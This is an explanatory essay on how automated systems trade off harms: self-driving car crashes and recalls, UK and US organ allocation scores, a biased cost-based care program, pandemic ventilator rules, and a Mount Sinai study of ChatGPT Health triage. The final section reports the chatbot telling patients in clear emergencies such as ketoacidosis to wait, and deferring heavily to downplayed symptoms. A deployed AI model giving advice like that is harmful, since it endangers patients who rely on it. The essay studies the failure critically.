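Waymo does not publish a comparison of deaths alone, because it has not driven far enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. In the data Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so it means little that Waymo had none in the study period.

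We would expect about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo would need to have had no more than one for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the lower number. For now, the closest substitute is the data on crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo had about three of these, compared with an expected 58.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash and published its report in 2019.

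| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | kept going |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switched between "vehicle" and "other" | kept going |
| 2.6 | bicycle | kept going |
| 1.5 | other, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle, in the car's path | began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounded an alarm and began to slow |

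The car detected the pedestrian when she was about 110 metres away. It was travelling at about 44 mph, and hard braking from that speed takes roughly 30 metres. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It sometimes treated her as a stationary object and sometimes as a vehicle or bicycle that would continue along its lane. Uber also had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software failed at both perception, because it kept changing her label, and prediction, because it did not foresee where she would walk.

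In the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car's response depended on how Uber had weighed harm. The company had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second after finding a hazard that called for an emergency manoeuvre. This gave it time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. When the delay ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow down gradually in that situation, rather than brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

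By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software detected the danger, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39 mph. A pedestrian is far more likely to survive the slower impact, but Uber's rule did not take that difference into account.

The earlier faults mattered even more. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. By then, Uber had removed the one-second delay and changed the software to brake hard even when that could only reduce the force of a crash. The delay was a reasonable precaution only if the operator was paying attention, and she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures.

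### False alarms and missed hazards

The delay in Uber's system implied a partial judgment about how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to brake for nothing, even though no engineer had to write that judgment down. Every system that brakes for hazards needs some rule for how sure it must be before it acts, and the threshold rule for the man with chest pain applies here too. Suppose that one alarm in 1,000 is a real person whom the car is about to hit. Braking at every alarm is right if hitting a person is more than 999 times as bad as a needless hard stop.

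It can be sensible for a car to wait for more evidence when a hazard is far away, because it loses little by checking. With 1.2 seconds left, a one-second check uses nearly all the time in which braking could help. A fixed delay therefore gives much less weight to a missed hazard when the hazard is close.

Needless braking can also injure people, usually when the vehicle behind fails to stop. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints that Tesla cars had braked suddenly for no apparent reason. An engineer who makes a car brake more readily to protect pedestrians may move some of the danger to the people in the car behind.

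Waymo's crash data offer a way to look for signs that its cars brake too readily. Its rate of injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another is 48% below the human benchmark. These crashes still make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about one in six of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes for driverless and human-driven cars, points out that a type of crash takes up a smaller share when its rate falls by more than the total. By the same arithmetic, a type that falls by less takes up a larger share, so a larger share does not by itself show that the cars brake too readily.

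Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by which car struck the other. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars. The 40% difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones.

### San Francisco, 2023

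On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The main fault was in the car's perception. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

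The crash also raises a question about how the software weighted possible harms, because the car moved when its software had lost track of a person it had just hit. Suppose that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. By the threshold rule, the car should stay where it is if there is at least a one-in-10,000 chance that somebody is underneath. A human driver who had felt the impact and could no longer see the woman would hardly be that sure she wasn't there. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

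Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. NHTSA later imposed a consent order on the company because it had left out the dragging when it reported the crash.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's driver-assistance systems require human supervision, so official findings usually divide the blame between driver and software. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck. It also faulted the truck driver for failing to yield, the Tesla driver for relying too much on the system, and Tesla for letting people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

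A Tesla recall in 2022 provides clearer evidence of a weighting choice. Tesla had programmed a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to roll through some all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only on roads with low speed limits and when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable the feature. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

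The cars had recognised the stop signs and rolled through them because Tesla had designed them to. Many human drivers do the same. A rolling stop saves a second or two but slightly increases the danger to anyone the cameras have missed. Tesla had judged that trade-off acceptable under those conditions, but the law requires a full stop whether or not the driver sees anyone.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. NHTSA documented Waymo cars driving past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall that December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Chen (2026) also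 reports the inquiry in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*.

The correction did not end the problem, and most of the reported incidents happened after it. That may be partly because Waymo's fleet has grown. It now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and the number of incidents can rise even while the rate per mile falls.

In the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation, the self-driving car stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it. The car had evidently detected something in its way, but it probably either did not recognise the bus's signals or did not apply the rule that goes with them. That rule requires drivers to stay stopped, and does not let them weigh the lost half-minute against the small chance that a child is about to step out.

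Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents in which its cars passed stopped school buses don't appear in the injury figures. A car could pass thousands of stopped buses before hitting a child, and its crash rate would not reflect that risk until then.

### Construction zones and the freeway order

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall report described more than a dozen such cases on freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and resumed them later that year.

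On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

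Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter.

Waymo's injury record, which the company has cited in earlier disputes, cannot settle this one because it compares the cars with human drivers only on surface streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison there. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a kind of error that is less common among human drivers. The cars run the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one is likely to mislead the next.

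It is not yet clear which fault was responsible. A car that drives into a closure may have missed the cones or misread which lane they closed. Before it lifts the restriction, the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software recognised workers ahead and gave their safety too little weight.

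### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

Waymo compared this with a computer model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). The company says the modelled driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph in the same situation. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the car's impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the modelled one.

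This comparison is good evidence of how quickly the car reacted once the child appeared. It is little evidence of whether 17 mph was the right speed beforehand, because it presumably gives both drivers the same approach speed. Braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed. The braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have stopped it before it reached the child if it had been travelling at about 16 mph (17² − 6² is about 16²). The modelled driver, who reacted later and slowed only to 14 mph, would have had to approach at about 10 mph to stop in time (17² − 14² is roughly 10²).

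Quick reactions therefore let a car drive faster than an attentive person at the same risk to a hidden child, or at the same speed with less risk. In choosing the car's speed, a company weighs the passenger's time against the child's safety, and it does so before any child appears.

### The careful and competent driver

The human standard in crash-rate comparisons is much less demanding than Waymo's modelled driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average human record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A car can have a better record than that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

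The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard. The government must write safety principles designed to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in existing British law, which is whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

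Courts can apply the careless-driving test even when nobody is injured. Judged the same way, a self-driving car that drove past a stopped school bus or into a closed work zone would fall short, however few people its fleet had hurt. A car that hit a child might meet the standard if it had approached at a careful speed and reacted faster than any person could.

The Act does not specify that speed. Passing 100 metres of parked cars takes about nine seconds longer at 10 mph than at 17 mph, and regulators, companies and eventually courts will have to decide when a careful driver would accept that delay.

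## How do the formulas that allocate organs and care rank patients?

Unlike British courts, which can decide case by case what a careful driver would do, a transplant service has to set its priorities in advance, because a donated liver lasts only hours outside the body and can save one patient, or two if surgeons split it. In March 2024, about 7,400 people in the UK were waiting for an organ, while only four or five people a day became donors, according to *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the waiting lists. NHS Blood and Transplant ranks many of the patients who need a liver by an allocation score, a number calculated for each patient that sets their place in the queue.

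### Who should come first

Suppose that one liver would suit any of three patients.

| Patient | Age | Expected survival without a transplant | Expected survival with one | Time waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3 months | 8 years | 1 month |
| B | 45 | 1 year | 21 years | 4 months |
| C | 25 | 5 years | 24 years | 3 years |

If urgency comes first, A gets the liver. *Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes this "sickest first" approach as the most widely accepted, and the best for reducing deaths on the waiting list. If the liver goes to the patient whose life it would extend most, B gets it, with a gain of 20 years. C would live longest after the operation but would gain less from it, because C would live for five years without it. If time waited decides, C comes first. A lottery would give all three an equal chance, but A might die because the liver went to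 someone who could have waited.

Giving priority to the worst-off could favor either A or C. A is the most urgent case, with the least time left, while C has had the fewest years of life and has been ill for the last three.

Most countries have ranked patients by urgency, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The UK, which chose a different approach, set up a working group in 2013 to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared the existing regional system with ranking patients by need, by benefit or by survival after transplant. Ranking by benefit led to the fewest deaths and the longest survival.

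The resulting policy still mixes several principles. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), super-urgent patients come first, in order of registration. If neither they nor several smaller priority groups take a liver, it usually goes to the main adult list, where a computer randomly picks one of two groups to receive it. There is a 90% chance that it picks patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom the service ranks by benefit. Otherwise it picks patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whom the service ranks by time waited. These conditions can ruin a life without shortening it much, so a score based on survival would probably put these patients near the bottom.

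### The Transplant Benefit Score

The UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018. Whenever a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a new score for each eligible patient from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind it. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between them:

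Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The five-year limit means that neither number can exceed 1,826 days. An invented example shows what this leaves out.

| | 25-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive in the next five, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, without it | 2 | 2 |
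| Score, in days | 913 | 913 |
| Expected years after the first five, with the liver | 30 | 12 |
| Expected years after the first five, without it | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over a lifetime, in years | 32.5 | 14.5 |

The younger patient stands to gain 18 more years, but the two have the same score. The service calculates scores to five decimal places, so in principle less than a second of extra predicted survival within the first five years could put the older patient ahead.

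The designers chose a five-year limit because they lacked data for longer periods. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. The group warned that the limit underestimated how much younger patients would gain, and that the model did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying.

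### Younger patients

In practice, younger patients usually score lower than older ones. In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of patients with chronic liver disease, using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 people assessed by the Edinburgh transplant unit. The table shows the median score for each age group, with severity measured by UKELD, a blood-test formula that the UK previously used to rank patients.

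| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The younger and older patients were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older patients' median score was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from the waiting-list model, which predicts that the younger patients would survive about 600 days longer without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days. Narayanan and colleagues explain that most patients do well for five years after a transplant, so a five-year limit makes their prospects look nearly the same. As a result, the score mostly measures need, although it was meant to weigh need against benefit.

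NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Part of the problem is that the scheme uses survival over five years as a proxy for years of life, which is a poor substitute when patients differ in age by decades. The predictions may also be wrong. The researchers who modelled the scores warn of biases in the waiting-list data. One likely problem is that doctors transplant many of the sickest patients, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without a new liver.

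The surveys about self-driving cars give little support to this result, since most respondents wanted either to favour the young or to ignore age. But respondents were choosing between equally certain deaths. On a waiting list, some patients are likely to die sooner than others, which is a reason to favour them if the aim is to prevent the next death. After the UK introduced the score, death rates on the list became more equal across age groups, and fewer patients died soon after joining it.

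The size of that improvement is uncertain. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one, so the differences cannot be attributed to the score alone.

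In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had struggled to find out how the score worked. A liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected similar claims about patients under 40. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they had the highest score, and another 285 by other routes.

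These figures show that young patients can reach the top of the list. They don't show that equally ill patients of different ages have the same chance, because they don't include how many young people were waiting or how ill they were. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60 in 2023. Younger patients already waited longer than older ones before the score was introduced, so the score did not create the whole gap.

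### When cancer seemed to help

The score's treatment of cancer was a clearer mistake. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else. The patients' predicted survival without a transplant typically doubled with a small tumour and rose by about half with a large one. They therefore seemed to need a liver less, and their scores fell.

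Among real patients, too, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score for most of the scheme's first three years. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

The designers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed in other ways, which might explain the result. Many people with cancer join the list because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well. As a group they could therefore survive longer than other patients, even though the tumour itself does not help them. The designers made an error in prediction; they had not decided that cancer patients' lives mattered less. The error was hard to find because it appeared only when researchers compared the two models on the same patient.

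### What has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the numbers in both models in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped giving patients without cancer a different score for being in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In April 2025, seven patient groups asked the service to look beyond five years and to count quality of life, in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. One patient who had a transplant at 39 described more than three years of waiting as "existing" rather than living.

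A review committee then proposed a larger change. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025, describes a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life, extra points for some diagnoses and a way for patients to appeal. The draft also recommended that the new score not use age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that by the end of the year the committee had finished its work and the project was moving to implementation. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the paper on cancer, is one of the two people leading that stage.

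A score based on need would give the 25-year-old and the 60-year-old in the invented example equal priority, as the present score does. It could stop ranking younger patients below equally ill older ones, but it would still not count their later decades of life. Counting those decades would favour the young, a different goal that would need its own justification.

### Spending in place of need

The best-known case of a bad proxy in medicine is a commercial program that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically became candidates for services such as additional nursing and easier access to appointments.

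The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. People who have trouble getting to a doctor, or have reason to distrust one, have lower medical costs even when they are no healthier.

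The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the cutoff score for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff to 46.5%.

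The researchers also trained new models on the same kinds of data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. With the researchers, it tested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

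The bias came almost entirely from using cost as a proxy for medical need. The hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest need, but the program predicted cost. It already did that well, so more accurate predictions of cost would have left the bias in place. Doctors could consider a patient's circumstances when deciding whom to enrol, but their decisions made up for only a small part of the gap.

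### Ventilators in the pandemic

In 2020, hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. Many American states had rules for that emergency, and most ranked patients by their chance of surviving, usually estimated with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 by how badly each is failing, then adds up the ratings. A high total normally means that a patient needs more help, but under these rules it lowered the patient's priority for a ventilator, because the aim was to save as many lives as possible.

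One widely copied scheme put patients with fewer than 6 SOFA points in the best of four groups and those with 12 or more in the worst. Serious long-term illness could lower a patient's priority further.

Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, tested SOFA on the records of 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. About a quarter of the patients were Black. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher SOFA score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. SOFA also overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of the rationing rules, the overestimate wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group.

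Part of the problem was creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. SOFA gives 2 points for a creatinine level of 2.0 to 3.4 milligrams per decilitre, whether the kidney problem is new or years old. Someone with 4 points from other organs and a long-standing creatinine level of 2.5 would therefore score 6 and fall from the first group to the second. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and the racial error shrank when the researchers left creatinine out of the score.

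The rules were meant to save the most lives, the preference people express most consistently in surveys. The fault was in how they predicted who would die. A different score, based on more laboratory results, predicted deaths better overall, but its errors by race were in the same direction. American hospitals rarely, if ever, had to use these rules to choose between patients, so the simulation is better evidence of what the rules would have done than of harm they caused.

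### Points for lungs

The American transplant network has gone furthest in expressing its priorities as numbers. It used to sort lung patients into groups by distance, age and other categories, so a lung could go to a patient just inside a boundary instead of a more urgent patient just outside it. In March 2023, it began ranking lung patients by a composite score of up to 100 points.

| What earns points | Maximum |
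|---|---|
| Danger of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Chance of surviving for five years after one | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| Short or easy transport of the lungs | 10 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |

Anyone can calculate trade-offs from these figures. A child gets 20 points that an adult does not, so an otherwise identical adult must score higher on urgency by four-fifths of the scale to match the child's total. The lung score also stops counting survival at five years, but it explicitly favors children by giving those 20 points only to candidates under 18.

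The network asked patients, donor families, doctors and members of the public to help set the weights. Participants compared two aims at a time and said how much more important one was than the other. If urgency and transport were the only aims, someone who rated urgency three times as important as transport would give them weights of 75% and 25%. A committee considered the answers alongside computer simulations of who would receive lungs, then put its proposal out for public comment.

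This is better than leaving the weights to whoever writes the software, but it has two problems. A person can say that urgency matters three times as much as transport without knowing how many deaths a point of either represents. The participants also chose to take part, like the visitors to the Moral Machine. Asking them to choose between whole patients, and learning the weights from each person's choices, would avoid the first problem but not the second.

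If the public disagrees with the lung score, then, the dispute is likely to be about its goals. The network did have to correct one weight, though. Patients with blood type O can only receive lungs from type O donors, while those donors' lungs can go to patients of any blood type. This put type O patients at a disadvantage, so the network gave them more points in September 2023, about six months after the score came into use.

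The network planned to extend composite scores to every organ, but progress has been slow. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) has long run the network for the government, and its *Liver & Intestinal Organ Transplantation Committee* still lists the change for livers and intestines as a project, with an update from summer 2024. Work on kidneys slowed in 2024, when officials pressed the network to deal first with organs going to patients out of turn.

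### Can people correct a formula?

An article on BMJ's blog argues that writing a formula forces its designers to state their values and how much each one counts. A written formula also lets other people test the result. Attia and colleagues found the cancer error by changing one fact about a simulated patient. Meredith didn't need to understand the statistics to discover how much her age mattered, because she could enter different numbers into a web app that a surgeon's team had built to calculate the score.

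Nobody can look up how much each factor counts in a doctor's judgement, as they can with a formula. A doctor who puts a young patient first may be thinking of the decades ahead, or may simply like her, and may not know which. A language model has no table of points either, but it can be asked to choose between the same two kidney patients thousands of times. Before the UK had formulas, it offered organs to the nearest transplant centre, which then chose a patient. NHS Blood and Transplant now describes that process as neither fair nor transparent.

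Publishing a formula does not ensure that anyone will fix its flaws, though. Patients warned about the five-year limit in 2015 and were still asking the NHS to change it ten years later. PSC Support, a charity, complains that the service left some agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant says that patients can question their ranking and will get an explanation, but the charity wants a formal appeal. An error in a national formula also affects everyone the formula ranks, not just one doctor's patients.

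Doctors at UK transplant centres still choose who receives most of the livers from donors declared dead after their hearts stopped. These livers have been used in about a quarter of liver transplants from deceased donors since March 2018. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline because it has let doctors help patients who wait a long time under the score, and wants it to continue until a new score has proved fair. But researchers can't test a centre's private decisions on simulated patients as they can a score, so it would be harder to discover whether doctors were passing over other patients.

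## What does a chatbot treat as worse, a missed emergency or a needless hospital visit?

Researchers can test a chatbot on invented patients, much as Attia and colleagues tested the UK's liver score. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York did this with ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They reported in *Nature Medicine* that February that the service advised the patient to wait in more than half of the clear emergencies.

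### The ChatGPT Health test

Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions covering 21 specialties. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. Their options were for the patient to stay at home, see a doctor within a few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues made 16 versions of each case, which produced 960 conversations. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance.

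According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, rating them as less urgent than the physicians did. It also over-triaged nearly 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, telling them to see a doctor. It did best with moderately urgent cases.

The service correctly sent patients with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Its failures involved worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

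The 52% figure is based on very few illnesses. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin and colleagues report that only 64 of the 960 versions were clear emergencies. In another 384, the physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether it had to be in an emergency department. Each vignette had 16 versions, so the 64 clear emergencies came from just four vignettes, and ChatGPT Health missed 33 of the 64. A supplementary set of textbook cases contained 128 more clear emergencies. If the service caught all of those, it missed 17% of the clear emergencies across both sets. Failing to recognise ketoacidosis is dangerous whatever the overall rate, but the 52% figure does not show how often the service would miss emergencies in general.

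Playing down the symptoms made a shift towards less urgent care much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7 according to the medical reference service epocrates. If 10% of patients would otherwise have received the less urgent advice, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 57%. A small shift could be reasonable, because a friend who says the pain is nothing may know something useful, but one this large is hard to defend in patients whose symptoms were otherwise the same. Race, sex and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, though a test with so few separate illnesses could miss a modest one.

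OpenAI disputed the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the service for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. OpenAI said in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

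Follow-up questions could help, but conversation also introduces errors. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an Oxford experiment in which people discussed an assigned medical scenario with a chatbot. Only 43% then decided correctly what to do next. One participant mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had," and the chatbot advised going to the emergency room. When another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, it recommended aspirin and staying at home.

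### Recovering a cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues used the method of their earlier diagnosis study on the vignettes to distinguish between models judging the danger poorly and models giving little weight to missing an emergency. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, and again asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

Suppose that a model gives four patients probabilities of 5%, 12%, 30% and 70%, and sends only the last two to hospital. It behaves as if its threshold lies somewhere between 12% and 30%. By the threshold rule, a threshold of *t* implies a cost ratio of:

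*k* = (1 − *t*)/*t*

The model's choices therefore fit any ratio between about 2.3 and 7.3. Testing more patients narrows the range, and Yamin and colleagues used 1,248 cases. Since no model applies its threshold perfectly, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of a referral rises with the stated probability, and took the threshold from it.

They also compared the models with ChatGPT Health's published results on the 64 clear emergencies and 512 clear non-emergencies.

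| | Emergencies caught | Non-emergencies sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | about 48% | about 10% |
| Other models, given no priorities | 94% to 100% | 12% to 28% |

(Healthcare Brew reports that the service sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room. That probably refers only to patients who could have stayed at home, while the 10% also covers people who needed a doctor's appointment.)

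All the models were good at ranking emergencies above other cases. The standard measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models scored 0.95 to 0.99 on a set of 64 emergencies and 512 other cases.

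A model can rank patients well and still give bad advice. If it rated every emergency at 4% and everyone else at 2%, it would have a perfect AUROC, but with a threshold of 50% for sending people to hospital, it would send nobody.

The least favourable combination of the other models' figures in the table is 94% of emergencies caught and 28% sent to hospital needlessly. A model with those rates would miss about 29 fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health but send about 92 more people to hospital needlessly. ChatGPT Health's results would therefore be preferable only if a missed emergency were less than about three times as bad as a needless visit, and few doctors would put the ratio that low.

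### How much of the gap is a matter of weighting?

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against sending people to hospital explains much of the under-triage. Their best evidence comes from GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%. The model evidently had enough medical knowledge to do much better than ChatGPT Health did.

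But needless referrals did not increase. If only the weighting had changed, they normally would have, because a lower threshold refers more people who don't need it as well as more who do. This suggests that the service had also been making decisions that did not follow the probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge. At the same rate of false alarms, decisions based on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, and no single cost ratio can account for the difference.

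A single ratio doesn't explain the service's other mistakes well either. A rule that only saved medical resources would have kept people with minor complaints at home, but ChatGPT Health told most of them to see a doctor. It seems to have avoided both ends of the triage scale. An analysis that records only whether a patient went to the emergency department cannot detect that pattern.

The chatbot's suicide alerts are even harder to explain by how it weighs missed emergencies against needless visits. Healthcare Brew reports that only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the crisis-line banner, and Mount Sinai reports that the banner appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described a plan for self-harm. If the chatbot gave little weight to missed crises, it would show fewer alerts, but the alerts in low-risk cases would disappear first.

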